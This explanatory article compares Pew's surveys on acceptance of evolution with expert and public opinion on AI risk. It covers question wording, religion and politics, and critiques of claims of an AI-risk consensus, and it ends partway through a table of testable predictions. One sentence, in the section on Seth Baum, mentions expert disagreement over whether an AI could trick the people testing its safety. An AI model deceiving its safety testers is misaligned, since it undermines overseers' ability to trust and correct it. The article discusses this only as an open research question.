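# Expert and public opinion on AI risk, compared with the Pew surveys on evolution

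## What did the Pew surveys find about scientists, the public and evolution?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes serious harm. The term covers everyday harms, such as lost jobs, false information and unfair automated decisions, as well as catastrophic and existential risks. A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity, and several surveys set the threshold at more than 10 percent of people within five years. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of human control over the future. Pollsters have asked AI researchers and the public about all of these, and a person can worry a lot about one and very little about another.

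Some writers expect opinion on the dangers of advanced AI to divide the way American opinion divides over evolution. In this evolution pattern, nearly all scientists accept a claim, a much smaller share of the public accepts it, and the public's answers vary with religion and politics. The figures usually cited for this pattern come from two pairs of surveys, in 2009 and 2014. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, ran them with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the general scientific society that publishes the journal *Science*.

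A popular summary of the results compares 97 percent of scientists with a third of the public, which suggests a gap of 65 percentage points. Both figures are real, but they come from different questions. On the question that produced the 97 percent, the gap was 36 points.

### Who answered

Each pair consisted of a telephone poll of US adults and an online poll of AAAS members. Pew Research Center's *Public Praises Science; Scientists Fault Public, Media* (2009) reports the first pair. Pew polled 2,001 adults from 28 April to 12 May 2009 and 2,533 AAAS members from 1 May to 14 June, with a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 2.5 percentage points for each group. Pew's *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* (2015) reports the second pair. Pew polled 2,002 adults from 15 to 25 August 2014, with a margin of 3.1 points, and 3,748 members from 11 September to 13 October, with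 a margin of 1.7 points.

"Scientists" in these surveys means AAAS members, which is a loose definition because anyone can join the society. Pew excluded members who lived abroad or taught in primary or secondary schools, but included every discipline. In 2014, half of the respondents were in the biomedical sciences (including agriculture), 11 percent in chemistry, 9 percent in the social sciences, 8 percent in physics and astronomy, and 7 percent in engineering. Only 5 percent were mathematicians or computer scientists, so very few can have been AI researchers. About seven in ten respondents held a doctorate, and a quarter had no job at the time.

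Although this group is broad, narrowing the definition of a scientist barely changed the result on evolution. Pew Research Center's follow-up, *An Elaboration of AAAS Scientists’ Views* (2015), reports that 98 percent of all members said that living things have evolved. The figure was 99 percent among the 1,627 who worked full time and held a doctorate in a medical, natural or physical science. It was also 99 percent among the 1,246 of those who had received a research grant in the past five years, and among the 1,055 full-time biomedical scientists with doctorates, who were closest to the subject.

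That finding about evolution does not hold for every topic. In the same survey, 68 percent of all members called the International Space Station a good investment for the country, but only 43 percent of full-time physicists with doctorates did. Surveys about AI define an expert in several ways, so their results may also depend on the definition.

Response rates were low, at a quarter of the members Pew contacted in 2009 and less than a fifth in 2014 (3,748 of 19,984). Pew weighted the answers to match the society's membership records, which corrects for imbalances such as too few students among the respondents, but not for differences in views that the records don't show. Still, those differences would have to be large to matter much. For the true 2014 figure across the whole membership to be as low as 90 percent, about 12 percent of the members who didn't reply would have to not say that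 humans evolved, compared with 2 percent of those who did reply.

The members also differed from the public politically. In the 2009 survey, 55 percent of them called themselves Democrats and 52 percent called themselves liberals, compared with 35 and 20 percent of the public. A gap between the two groups' answers may therefore come only partly from what scientists know about biology, though the 97 or 98 percent figure still describes what scientists think.

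### The two-step question

Pew asked both groups the same two questions in both years. Respondents first said whether living things, including humans, have evolved over time or have always had their present form. Pew then asked only those who chose evolution whether it happened through "natural processes such as natural selection" or whether a supreme being guided it in order to create humans and other life as it exists today. Pew randomized the order of the options, so neither answer had the advantage of always coming first.

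The table gives the results as percentages of each whole group. The three rows that begin with a dash divide up the first row.

| Answer | AAAS members 2009 | US adults 2009 | AAAS members 2014 | US adults 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living things have evolved | 97 | 61 | 98 | 65 |
| – through natural processes | 87 | 32 | 90 | 35 |
| – with a supreme being's guidance | 8 | 22 | 8 | 24 |
| – no answer on how | 2 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
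| Living things have always had their present form | 2 | 31 | 2 | 31 |
| No answer or don't know | 1 | 8 | under 0.5 | 4 |

(Some columns miss their totals by a point because of rounding.)

The 32 percent is a share of all adults, including those who rejected evolution in the first question and were never asked the second. The table's figures of 32, 22 and 7 percent add up to the 61 percent who accepted evolution. NCSE's *Views on evolution among the public and scientists*, a summary by the National Center for Science Education, an American group that defends the teaching of evolution, wrongly presents the 32 percent as a share of the people who accepted evolution. That would mean only about 20 percent of adults (32 percent of 61 percent) believed in evolution by natural processes. For 2014, Pew Research Center's *Evolution and Perceptions of Scientific Consensus* (2015) states that the 35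 and 24 percent are shares of all adults.

A little over half of the Americans who said that life evolved attributed it to natural processes, compared with about nine in ten of the AAAS members who accepted evolution. The share among Americans was 52 percent in 2009 (32 out of 61) and 54 percent in 2014 (35 out of 65).

The members' answers are a clear case of expert consensus, which means that nearly all relevant experts agree a claim is true. Pew asked each member which statement was closer to their view, and nearly all of them picked the same one. Surveys of AI experts mostly ask for probabilities instead, and an average of those can look like a consensus when there is none. For example, if half of a group of researchers put the chance of some disaster at zero and the other half put it at 10 percent, the average is 5 percent, an estimate that none of them gave.

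Pew also asked adults whether scientists generally agree that humans evolved. In 2009, 60 percent said yes and 28 percent said no; in 2014, 66 percent said yes and 29 percent said no. Even among adults who said in 2014 that living things have always had their present form, 47 percent thought that scientists generally agree on evolution, so they knew where scientists stood and disagreed with them.

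### Where "97 percent against a third" goes wrong

Pew's surveys allow two like-for-like comparisons, one for each step, in which experts and the public answered the same question with the same answer options. The popular contrast is not one of them.

| Comparison | 2009 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Life has evolved (first step for both groups) | 97 − 61 = 36 points | 98 − 65 = 33 points |
| Life evolved through natural processes (second step for both groups) | 87 − 32 = 55 points | 90 − 35 = 55 points |
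| Scientists' first step against the public's second step | 97 − 32 = 65 points | 98 − 35 = 63 points |

The last row compares the scientists' answer on whether evolution happened with the public's answer on how it happened. Someone who believes that God guided evolution counts towards the 97 percent if surveyed as an AAAS member, but falls outside the 32 percent in the telephone poll and so looks like someone who rejects evolution. In 2009, 22 percent of adults held this belief, and another 7 percent accepted evolution without saying how it came about. Together, these 29 percent account for the difference between the 65-point gap in the last row and the 36-point gap when both groups are compared on whether evolution happened.

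The mistake is easy to make because the chapter with the evolution results, Pew Research Center's *Evolution, Climate Change and Other Issues* (2009), gives the 97, 87 and 32 percent figures within two sentences. A reader who wants a single striking contrast will tend to compare 97 percent with 32 percent. Pew correctly compares 87 percent with 32 percent.

Pew's headline figures can also mislead readers who compare the two years, because they measure different gaps between scientists and the public. In 2009 Pew gave prominence to the 55-point gap on natural processes, but in 2015 it headed its section on evolution with the 33-point first-step gap. The natural-processes gap did not shrink in those five years, though comparing the two headlines would suggest a 22-point drop.

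The first-step gap narrowed from 36 to 33 points, but this change is too small to draw conclusions from. Public acceptance rose from 61 to 65 percent, and with margins of error of 2.5 and 3.1 points, that rise could easily be chance. Pew also asked adults the same questions in spring 2013 and in February and March 2014, and found 60 and 61 percent acceptance. If the rise was real, nearly all of it happened in the five months before August 2014, which seems unlikely. Pew describes public beliefs over the period as roughly stable.

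The trend figures in Pew Research Center's *May 2009 General Public Science Survey* (2009) show 48 percent of adults accepting evolution in 2005 and 51 percent in 2006. Pew warns against comparing these figures directly with later ones, so they don't clearly show a longer rise in acceptance. The question was worded differently in the earlier polls, and interviewers had first asked people whether they believed in God, which may have affected their answers about evolution.

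Which of the two like-for-like gaps to quote depends on the claim at issue. Someone who believes in guided evolution agrees with scientists that living things have changed over time but disagrees with most of them about the cause. The gap is a little over 30 points on whether evolution happened and 55 points on whether it happened through natural processes. Both gaps are large and fit the evolution pattern, since acceptance also varied strongly with religion and party. Some other subjects in the 2014 surveys, including the safety of genetically modified food, produced wider gaps than the 33 points on whether evolution happened.

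### One question instead of two

All of these figures depend on Pew's decision to ask in two steps. A respondent who believes that God brought about humanity through evolution must first choose between "evolved" and "present form", without knowing that a chance to mention God is coming. Pew later tested how much this matters, using a wave of its American Trends Panel, a standing group of adults who answer its surveys. It published the results in February 2019 in *How highly religious Americans view evolution depends on how they’re asked*. The fuller report on the experiment, Pew Research Center (2019), gives the fieldwork dates as 23 April to 6 May 2018.

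An article in Scientific American sets out the design. Pew assigned respondents at random to one of two versions. Half got the familiar two steps: have humans evolved or always existed in their present form, and, for those who said evolved, did God guide or allow the process or have no involvement in it? The other half got a single question with three options:

- humans evolved through processes such as natural selection, and God or a higher power had no role;
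- humans evolved through processes that God or a higher power guided or allowed;
- humans have always existed in their present form.

Because chance alone decided who saw which version, a difference between the halves beyond ordinary sampling error must come from the format.

Among respondents asked in two steps, 68 percent said that humans evolved and 31 percent said that they have always had their present form. Among those asked a single question, the figures were 81 and 18 percent. The two-step figures are very close to the 65 and 31 percent from the 2014 telephone poll, although the wording had changed somewhat, so the experiment's result probably applies to the earlier surveys too.

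Most of the change between the two question formats came from religious groups. Among white evangelical Protestants, 66 percent rejected human evolution when they answered in two steps, while 62 percent accepted it when they saw all three options at once. Among black Protestants, rejection fell from 59 to 27 percent. Catholics' answers changed less. White mainline Protestants and people with no religion gave about the same answers either way. Among people with no religion, acceptance was 87 percent in one version and 88 percent in the other.

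Pew thinks some Americans accept evolution but hesitate to say so when the first question seems to be about whether they side with religious or secular people, and that they stop hesitating when the same answer lets them say God had a role. The people whose answers depended on the format were mainly those who believe God had a role, which fits this explanation better than the alternative, that a three-way question draws people without firm views to the middle option. The alternative may be partly right, but a general pull towards the middle should also have changed mainline Protestants' answers, and it did not.

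Science and Belief in Society's *Are there 100,000,000 creationists in the USA?* suggests calling the people such polls count "survey creationists", because the structure of a question can radically change their number. In Pew's experiment, 13 percent of adults, or tens of millions of people, counted as creationists or not depending on which form they got.

Pew did not put the single question to AAAS members, so there is no like-for-like figure for the gap between scientists and the public. But 98 percent of members had already accepted evolution in the two-step version, so their figure could hardly rise, and it is hard to think of a reason why the extra option would lower it. The gap on whether evolution happened would be 17 points if members stayed at 98 percent, and 19 if all of them accepted evolution. Either gap is little more than half of the 33 points that Pew reported for 2014.

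The gap over natural processes shows no such drop. Word&Way's *Belief in Evolution Polls Higher When God Part of Poll* reports that the 81 percent who accepted evolution on the single question consisted of 33 percent who saw no divine role and 48 percent who saw divine guidance. The 33 percent is close to the 35 percent of adults who chose natural processes in 2014, and more than 50 points below the scientists' 90 percent. The comparison is rough because a believer might accept "natural processes such as natural selection" but reject the stronger statement that "God had no role".

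## Why do many Americans reject what nearly all scientists accept?

There are four common explanations for the gap over evolution. People may know too little science, reject evolution for religious reasons, follow their political side, or not realise that scientists agree. All four can be partly true, but they call for different remedies. If people simply lacked knowledge (the "knowledge-deficit" account), better science teaching would close the gap, and religious and secular people with the same education would give much the same answers.

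### Acceptance over time

Acceptance of evolution has risen, and any explanation of why many Americans reject it has to allow for that. To trace the rise, Jon Miller of the University of Michigan and six colleagues, including Glenn Branch of the NCSE, combined 35 years of national surveys in *Public acceptance of evolution in the United States, 1985–2020* (2022; first published August 2021). Adults in these surveys agreed or disagreed with the same statement, which was that present-day humans "developed from earlier species of animals". The constant wording matters because Pew's experiment showed that a change of format alone can shift the result by 13 points.

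Americans split about evenly on this statement from 1985 to 2007, according to the University of Michigan's press release *Study* (2021). Agreement then rose from 40 to 54 percent over the decade to 2019, and became the majority view in 2016. The National Center for Science Education's *Evolution accepted by a majority of Americans at last* gives the 2020 result as 52 percent accepting and 36 percent rejecting, which leaves 12 percent unsure.

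Gallup, which has polled Americans about human origins since 1982, found a change in the same direction. *Majority Still Credits God for Humankind, but Not Creationism* reports that the share of adults who say God created humans in their present form within the past 10,000 years fell from a peak of 47 percent in 1999 to 37 percent in May 2024. The share who say humans evolved without God nearly tripled over the same period, to 24 percent.

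Miller and colleagues link the rise in acceptance of evolution mainly to education, since the share of Americans with a college degree almost doubled between 1988 and 2018. Gallup links it to the decline of religion. Both changes happened at once, so the trend alone can't show how much each contributed. But people leaving strict religion can't fully explain the rise, because acceptance also grew among those who stayed. Among the most fundamentalist Americans in Miller's surveys, acceptance rose from 8 percent in 1988 to 32 percent in 2019, while that group shrank only slightly in the last decade.

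The rise may have stopped for now. Miller's figure was no higher in 2020 than in 2019, and Gallup found no significant change between 2019 and 2024. Branch's *Vast majority of Americans accept human evolution, new survey finds* summarises Pew's newest survey, of 36,908 adults between July 2023 and March 2024. With the three-option question, 80 percent said that humans evolved, compared with 81 percent in the 2018 experiment.

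Acceptance of evolution looks much lower in a still newer poll. Research Co.'s *Canadians and Americans at Odds on Origin of Humans on Earth* (2026) reports that 47 percent of Americans accepted it in June 2026. The table compares the three latest polls, in percent of US adults.

| Poll | Humans evolved | Humans have always had, or God created them in, their present form |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2023–24 | 80 (33 without God, 47 with God's guidance or permission) | 17 |
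| Gallup, May 2024 | 58 (24 without God, 34 with God's guidance) | 37 |
| Research Co., June 2026 | 47 (no separate option for guided evolution) | 39 |

The pollsters asked different questions, so these figures don't show that acceptance collapsed in two years. Research Co. asked people to choose between evolution and creation by God, each "definitely" or "probably", according to the National Center for Science Education's *A new poll of Canadians and Americans on evolution and creationism*. Someone who believes that God guided evolution had no answer that fitted, and 14 percent said they weren't sure. Gallup offered guided evolution, but its creationist option also mentions God. Pew's creationist option is only that humans have existed in their present form since the beginning of time. Someone who wants to give God a role can therefore choose either answer in Gallup's poll, but only guided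 evolution in Pew's. This probably explains part of the difference between 37 and 17 percent.

### Religion and politics

Miller and colleagues found that religious fundamentalism was the strongest predictor of rejecting evolution. Their scale combined belief in a personal God who hears prayers, a literal reading of the Bible, how often people pray and attend services, and agreement that "we depend too much on science and not enough on faith". About 30 percent of Americans count as fundamentalists on this scale. In 2019, according to the National Center for Science Education, 32 percent of people with the highest scores accepted evolution, compared with 91 percent of those with the lowest.

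Some of that 59-point difference comes from the scale itself. A person who reads the story of creation literally has already rejected evolution, so the item about the Bible nearly repeats the question about evolution. Church attendance overlaps less with the evolution question, and it also predicts rejection. Pew Research Center's *Americans, Politics and Science Issues* (2015) breaks down the 2014 answers by attendance and party. The table gives the percentage of each group who said that living things have always had their present form.

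| | Attend services at least weekly | Attend less often |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans and people who lean Republican | 53 | 30 |
| Democrats and people who lean Democratic | 44 | 16 |

Democrats who attended religious services every week were more likely to reject evolution than Republicans who attended less often. The gap between weekly and less frequent attenders was 23 points among Republicans and 28 among Democrats, while the gap between the parties was 9 points among weekly attenders and 14 among less frequent attenders.

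Politics still matters separately from religion. Pew used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic matters when the others stay the same. Evangelical Protestants were 30 points less likely to accept evolution than people with no religion, and mainline Protestants were 18 points less likely. Ideology was a better predictor than party. Conservatives were 18 points less likely to accept evolution than liberals, while Republicans were 10 points less likely than Democrats.

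In Miller's 2019 survey, 34 percent of conservative Republicans and 83 percent of liberal Democrats accepted evolution. This 49-point gap overstates the effect of politics because it leaves out everyone in between and does not adjust for religion. In 2026, Research Co. found that 57 percent of all Democrats and 39 percent of all Republicans accepted evolution, an 18-point gap.

The evidence is mixed on Miller's claim that beliefs about evolution are becoming more politicised. The gap between the parties in Pew's surveys grew from 10 points in 2009 to 24 in 2013. In August 2014 it was 15 points, although that figure also counts people who only lean towards a party. The gap could also widen without anyone changing their mind about evolution, if people who reject it moved to the Republican party.

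A party divide over evolution does not by itself make a country's overall acceptance low. In Canada, Research Co. found that 79 percent of voters for the left-wing New Democratic Party accepted evolution, compared with 53 percent of Conservative voters. That gap is wider than the American one, yet 62 percent of all Canadians accepted evolution, and Canadian Conservatives were almost as likely to accept it as American Democrats.

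Many religious Americans object less to evolution than to leaving God out of it. Of the white evangelical Protestants who were asked the single question in Pew's experiment, 58 percent chose evolution guided by God and 4 percent chose evolution without God, according to Christianity Today's *Origins Opinion Surveys Evolve from ‘How’ to ‘Who’* (2019).

Most Americans who reject evolution also do not think they are opposing science. In Pew Research Center's *Religion and views of science* (2025), 35 percent of highly religious Americans say that science and religion are mostly in conflict, compared with 73 percent of the least religious. Among all Americans who identify with a religion, only 8 percent say that science does more harm than good. Rejection of evolution is several times as common, so general hostility to science is a poor explanation for it.

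### Knowledge helps some people more than others

People who know more science are more likely to accept evolution. Pew asked six factual science questions in 2014, and 76 percent of people who did well on them accepted evolution, compared with 54 percent of the rest. Acceptance was 81 percent among people with a postgraduate degree and 56 percent among those with no education beyond high school. Miller and colleagues also found that science literacy, college science courses and a college degree were the strongest predictors of acceptance.

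These differences don't account for the whole gap. Adjusting for religion, politics, education and other characteristics cut the difference between Pew's more and less knowledgeable groups from 22 points to 12. Acceptance of evolution was still 17 points lower among people with postgraduate degrees than among AAAS members. Among college graduates, 76 percent of those with a science degree accepted evolution, compared with 75 percent of those with a degree in another field.

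A stricter test is whether knowledge brings people with different loyalties closer together. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, tested this with the General Social Survey, a large national survey run from the University of Chicago. They used its 2006 and 2010 rounds, which covered human evolution, the Big Bang, stem cell research, climate change, nanotechnology and genetically modified (GM) food. The survey recorded how conservative respondents were, on a seven-point scale, and whether they called their religion liberal, moderate or fundamentalist. It also recorded their level of education, whether they had taken science courses in both high school and college, and their score out of 11 on a science literacy test.

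For each topic, Drummond and Fischhoff first estimated how each characteristic related to people's answers. They then added one interaction at a time, which tests whether, for example, the link between education and people's answers differs between liberals and conservatives. Because they ran many tests, they discussed only results that would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

Both the political and religious divides on evolution were wider among people with more education and among those who had taken science courses. The political divide was also wider among people with higher literacy scores. The religious divide appeared to widen with literacy scores too, but that result was too weak to rule out chance. None of these measures was associated with a wider divide on GM food or nanotechnology.

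The divide widened because more science-literate liberals were much more likely to accept evolution than less literate ones, while conservatives were about equally likely to accept it whatever their literacy. The widening therefore doesn't mean that science literacy turns conservatives against evolution. On average, each extra correct answer on the test went with about 11 percent higher odds of accepting evolution. If that average holds for political moderates, the size of the interaction implies that the odds rose by roughly 24 percent per correct answer for extreme liberals and hardly at all for extreme conservatives.

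This is hard to reconcile with a pure knowledge-deficit account, which predicts that people's answers converge as they learn more. Drummond and Fischhoff offer several explanations. Knowledgeable people may be better at finding arguments for what they already believe, or their confidence may grow faster than their knowledge. They may also be more aware of which position their political or religious group has taken. The last explanation would account for the result for GM food, because these groups had not taken clear sides on it at the time.

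The GM food result matters for AI because it shows that the public can disagree with scientists about a technology without dividing by politics or religion. It is weaker evidence than the evolution result because fewer people answered the questions, about 830 compared with 2,058, so Drummond and Fischhoff could have missed small effects.

Their data also can't show that education causes polarisation, a division of opinion along lines of political or religious identity. Nobody assigned people to take science courses. Conservatives who already accept evolution may choose different courses from other conservatives, and religious students may attend colleges that teach the subject differently. Each person answered only once, so the surveys don't show whether anyone's views changed as they learned. The answers date from 2006 and 2010, before most of the rise that Miller and colleagues found.

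### What an answer about evolution measures

Some people who say that evolution is false may understand the theory well. In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* (2015), Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people use their beliefs on contested topics both to draw on scientific knowledge and to protect their identity as members of a group. His first example is evolution. On this view, a churchgoer who answers "false" to Miller's statement may be saying what kind of person they are, and the answer reveals little about how much biology they know.

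Kahan tested this by changing the wording. About 55 percent of Americans said the standard statement was true, but 81 percent did when he put "According to the theory of evolution" in front of it. *When Beliefs and Facts Collide* (2014), an article about this research, reports that on the standard statement, the gap between more and less religious people was wider among those who knew more mathematics and science. With the added words, more and less religious people who scored high in those subjects gave virtually the same answers.

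In a later blog post, *Weekend update*, Kahan calls such a person a "knowing disbeliever" and says he is puzzled by how they think. Similar students may get misleadingly low scores on tests of what they know about evolution. *Conflation between knowledge and acceptance may contribute to the knowledge gap*, a paper from January 2026, suggests that religious people may appear to know less than they do when a test confuses knowledge with acceptance of evolution.

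A good objection to Kahan's argument is that the added words change what the question is about. A creationist can correctly report what the theory of evolution says without believing it, just as an atheist can correctly say what happens "according to the Bible". The new wording is a better test of knowledge, but the old wording measures whether people accept that humans evolved, which is what Miller and colleagues used it for.

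The experiment also doesn't show why people reject a theory they understand. They may be signalling loyalty to their group, as Kahan proposes, or they may sincerely believe that scripture is a better source on human origins than biology. Both motives produce the same pair of answers. The strongest form of either explanation doesn't easily account for the rise in acceptance among fundamentalists, whose religious identity has not changed.

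Whichever motive is more common, more facts about fossils are unlikely to persuade someone who thinks accepting evolution means giving up their faith. Some teachers therefore try to reduce this perceived conflict. "Conflict reducing practices in evolution education are associated with increases in evolution acceptance," according to the title of a large study of college biology students from December 2024. Because the study followed ordinary teaching, other differences between courses could explain part of the result.

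### Telling people that scientists agree

"Consensus messaging" means telling people how many scientists agree, in the hope that they will agree too. The best-known example is the campaign to publicise the finding that 97 percent of climate scientists think humans are causing global warming. Consensus messaging can only work on people who don't already know that scientists agree, and about two-thirds of the adults Pew surveyed in 2014 already knew this about evolution.

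Some evidence supports such messages. In 2014, 76 percent of people who accepted evolution said scientists agree about it, compared with 47 percent of those who rejected it. In Pew's regression, people who thought scientists agree were 18 points more likely to accept evolution than otherwise similar people who did not. Drummond and Fischhoff found that people with more confidence in the scientific community were more likely to accept its conclusions. This was about as true of conservatives and religious fundamentalists as of others.

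The same figures also fit the reverse explanation, that people first reject evolution and then prefer to think scientists are divided. White evangelical Protestants, the group most likely to reject evolution among those Pew compared, were almost evenly split on whether scientists agree. Black Protestants fit this explanation less well. 63 percent said that scientists agree, yet 47 percent said that living things have always had their present form, so a fair number must have known of the consensus and rejected it.

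Kahan doubts that messages repeating the scientists' position address the real problem. He finds that Americans from different cultural groups disagree very little about what science knows about climate change, and that the controversy comes from the groups' competition for status. Such messages would then tell most people something they already know. The argument applies less fully to evolution, because about a third of adults in 2014 did not say that scientists agree about it.

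Pew's figures allow a rough estimate of how much acceptance would rise if everyone knew about the scientific consensus. If knowing about it caused the whole 18-point difference, informing that remaining third would raise acceptance among all adults by about 6 points, from 65 to 71 percent. A more generous estimate assumes that everyone who rejected evolution and thought that scientists disagree would change their mind once they learned of the consensus. They were about 14 percent of adults, so more than half of the 33-point gap would remain. Another 15 percent of adults rejected evolution even though they knew that scientists accept it.

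## Who has compared doubt about AI risk with doubt about evolution, and what does the comparison predict?

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reviews the reasons people give for dismissing AI risk and compares these people with deniers of other sciences. He argues that there is a consensus that AI is dangerous enough to need serious safety work, and that people who reject this consensus without good grounds resemble climate change deniers. He also argues that doubt carries over from one science to another, so people who doubt evolution, for instance, tend to doubt AI risk as well.

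Yampolskiy mentions evolution only in this one example. He models "AI risk denial" mainly on climate change denial, and adapts his definition from Wikipedia's article on that subject.

His doubters also differ from people who doubt evolution. Scientists accept evolution and much of the public doesn't, but he most wants to persuade AI researchers. He writes that AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, began outside universities because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical. The equivalent in biology would be if most biologists doubted evolution and only a small group of specialists accepted it.

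### Do people who doubt evolution also doubt AI risk?

Yampolskiy supports the third step with one footnote, which links to an archived February 2011 post on discoverynews.org. The site belongs to the Discovery Institute, an American think tank that promotes intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of a designer. Such a post can show, at most, that one writer or organisation doubted both evolution and AI risk. Showing that people who doubt evolution are more likely to doubt AI risk would require a survey that asks the same people about both, and Yampolskiy cites none.

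Other intelligent-design sources suggest why the two doubts might go together. Someone who believes that a mind needs more than matter has a reason to doubt that a machine could ever outthink people. In the ID the Future podcast episode *What Does Artificial Intelligence Mean for Intelligent Design?* (2011), released the same month as the post, Jay Richards, who has edited a book about critics of "strong AI", discussed IBM's question-answering computer Watson. According to the *Salvo* magazine article *It Comes Naturally*, intelligent-design theorists "do not see AI as an emerging alien intelligence". One of them, Bill Dembski, likens the search for a creative machine self to the old search for a tiny human inside the embryo.

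But these are a few committed advocates, and they doubt that machines can think. A person can share that doubt and still worry about AI-guided weapons or false information.

The best-known sceptic in the same paragraph of the paper is Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society and a prominent defender of evolution. He argues that doomsday scenarios depend on a long chain of "ifs". His example alone can't refute a claim about averages, but establishing that claim would also take more evidence than one post.

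### Whose consensus is it?

Yampolskiy finds a "broad consensus" in the AI safety community "and beyond it" that AI's dangers deserve resources. He cites as evidence open letters with thousands of signatures and industry coalitions with similar aims.

Open letters are weak evidence of consensus because only people who agree sign them, and nobody knows how many others read them and declined. Pew's figure for scientists who accept evolution is a share of all respondents, including those who disagreed. The letters also support a course of action, and a researcher can favour safety work while thinking a disaster very unlikely, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

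He also quotes a 2009 panel on the long-term future of AI, organised by the main scientific society for AI research. The panel's members were sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems.

His general answer to sceptics of this kind is that most AI researchers are the wrong experts, because specialising in a subfield such as computer vision doesn't make them experts on safety. He points out that someone who knows everything about cement may not know where a building's emergency exits should go. This point is reasonable and has some support. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, reports that the least concerned participants were also the least familiar with safety concepts.

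But this answer means that the consensus holds only among the experts he counts. He also answers that majorities don't decide facts. He notes that most scientists were once wrong about continental drift, and that 2 + 2 = 5 would be false even if every mathematician believed it. That is true, but it applies equally to agreement among safety researchers. The comparison with evolution also depends on head counts mattering, because most people who accept evolution have never examined a fossil and rely on the near-unanimity of the scientists who have.

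Counting only AI safety researchers as experts could be criticized as circular, because people seldom choose a career in AI safety unless they already think AI is dangerous. Their agreement may reflect little more than who joins the field.

Luke Muehlhauser ran into the same difficulty in *Is my view contrarian?*, an essay on how to tell whether a belief goes against expert opinion. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects, would probably have an extremely bad impact in the long run. A survey of leading AI researchers suggested that they somewhat disagreed, but he thought most of them had read little about the question. He considered asking "AGI impact experts" instead, but found no credential that would identify them. He compared the problem to judging whether atheism is a minority view among experts, which depends on whether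 the experts are theologians or physicists.

Selection affects biology too, since few creationists become evolutionary biologists. This does not undermine the consensus on evolution, because agreement was almost as strong among all AAAS members, including chemists and engineers with no professional reason to accept evolution, as among biomedical scientists. The same reasoning would apply to a consensus on AI risk if computer-vision researchers and safety researchers gave nearly the same answers.

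A defender of Yampolskiy could reply that expertise causes concern. Yampolskiy writes that an intelligent person can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and stay unconvinced. The survey of 111 experts fits this explanation, but it fits equally well if worry leads people to read more about safety. Researchers could separate the two explanations by recording people's opinions before and after they study the subject. They could also avoid circular reasoning by defining experts by what they know or have published, before asking what they believe.

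He doesn't treat safety researchers as neutral judges either. He says AI developers have a conflict of interest because their income and reputation depend on AI, and admits that he would benefit if the safety field grew. He sensibly suggests that juries of scientists from other fields might judge the evidence better, though nobody needs such juries for evolution.

### Scepticism about machines that don't exist yet

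Yampolskiy accuses people of denial only if they dismiss the risk from existing AI systems. He uses the word scepticism for doubts about superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than humans. Such systems don't exist, so nobody can test whether they are safe, and he grants that the evidence "is not as strong".

This is a large concession, because the disputed claim is that future systems could kill or disempower humanity, and he allows that doubting it is not denial. People can check directly whether current systems can discriminate or help criminals, so that claim needs little support from a comparison with evolution. No one has built a superintelligence yet, so there is no evidence from one comparable to the fossils and genetic evidence for evolution.

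In a longer sequel, *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) call people denialists if they dismiss the idea that AI is dangerous, and sceptics if they accept that it could do harm but doubt how much. Someone who is certain that superintelligence would be harmless is therefore a denialist under these definitions, but a sceptic under the earlier paper's definitions.

Yampolskiy has a better argument that doesn't depend on either label. He says developers should have to show that their systems are safe, as the makers of other products do. He could be right even if experts were evenly divided about the danger.

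### Worried writers who see no consensus

Some people who take AI risk seriously deny that any consensus like the one on evolution exists. Holden Karnofsky, in his essay *AI Timelines*, written when he helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of "transformative" AI at more than 10 percent by 2036 and about two-thirds by 2100. He used "transformative" to mean powerful enough to bring about a radically different future. But he said that such claims had no robust expert consensus behind them like the one supporting action on climate change.

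Karnofsky thinks there is no field of experts on when such AI will arrive, because the relevant questions are spread across AI, neuroscience, economics, history and philosophy, and no job or credential covers them all. The same reasoning applies to the dangers of AI. He agrees with Yampolskiy that AI researchers alone aren't enough, and compares relying on them to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, but he doesn't propose relying on safety researchers instead. He also isn't sure that the subject suits an academic field, because predicting an election is a different activity from political science.

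He thinks people who doubt AI risk aren't contradicting settled science, but that others should still act on the danger before the science is settled. A field could take decades to form, which may be too long, and critics are more likely to look for flaws in a claim once others take it seriously.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute reaches a similar view of the experts in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018). He borrows heavily from research on climate misinformation but finds "rather little consensus" about superintelligence. At the time, experts disagreed about whether it was possible, when it might arrive and whether an AI could trick the people testing its safety. Baum calls some statements plainly false, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that he knew of no projects to build AGI, when a survey had identified 45. On many other points, nobody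 could yet tell which side was misinformed. He therefore recommends using the best possible analysis to work towards a consensus before publicising one.

*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* also has a fairer version of the "wrong experts" argument, which compares AI researchers who work on narrow tasks with television weather forecasters, who are experts on a subject close to climate change but not on climate itself. Meteorologists as a group have been more sceptical of global warming than most other earth scientists, but climate science, an established field with its own measurements, shows that the sceptics are wrong. The two sides of the AI debate disagree about whether AI safety research can show the same about sceptics of AI risk.

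Critics of the AI industry deny the consensus for another reason. In his Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan writes that the story of a coming superintelligence has "very little to do with any scientific consensus" and comes from "particular corridors of power".

### Five features that surveys can test

These arguments leave open whether opinion on AI risk resembles opinion on evolution, but the comparison implies five predictions that surveys can test. The thresholds in the table are judgement calls based on the size of the evolution results, and a finding between them is inconclusive.

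| Feature | For evolution | What would confirm it for AI risk | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-unanimous experts | 97 to 98 percent of AAAS members accept it | At least 90 percent of AI experts affirm the danger, whichever definition of an expert the survey uses | A quarter or more reject it, or the result depends on the definition |
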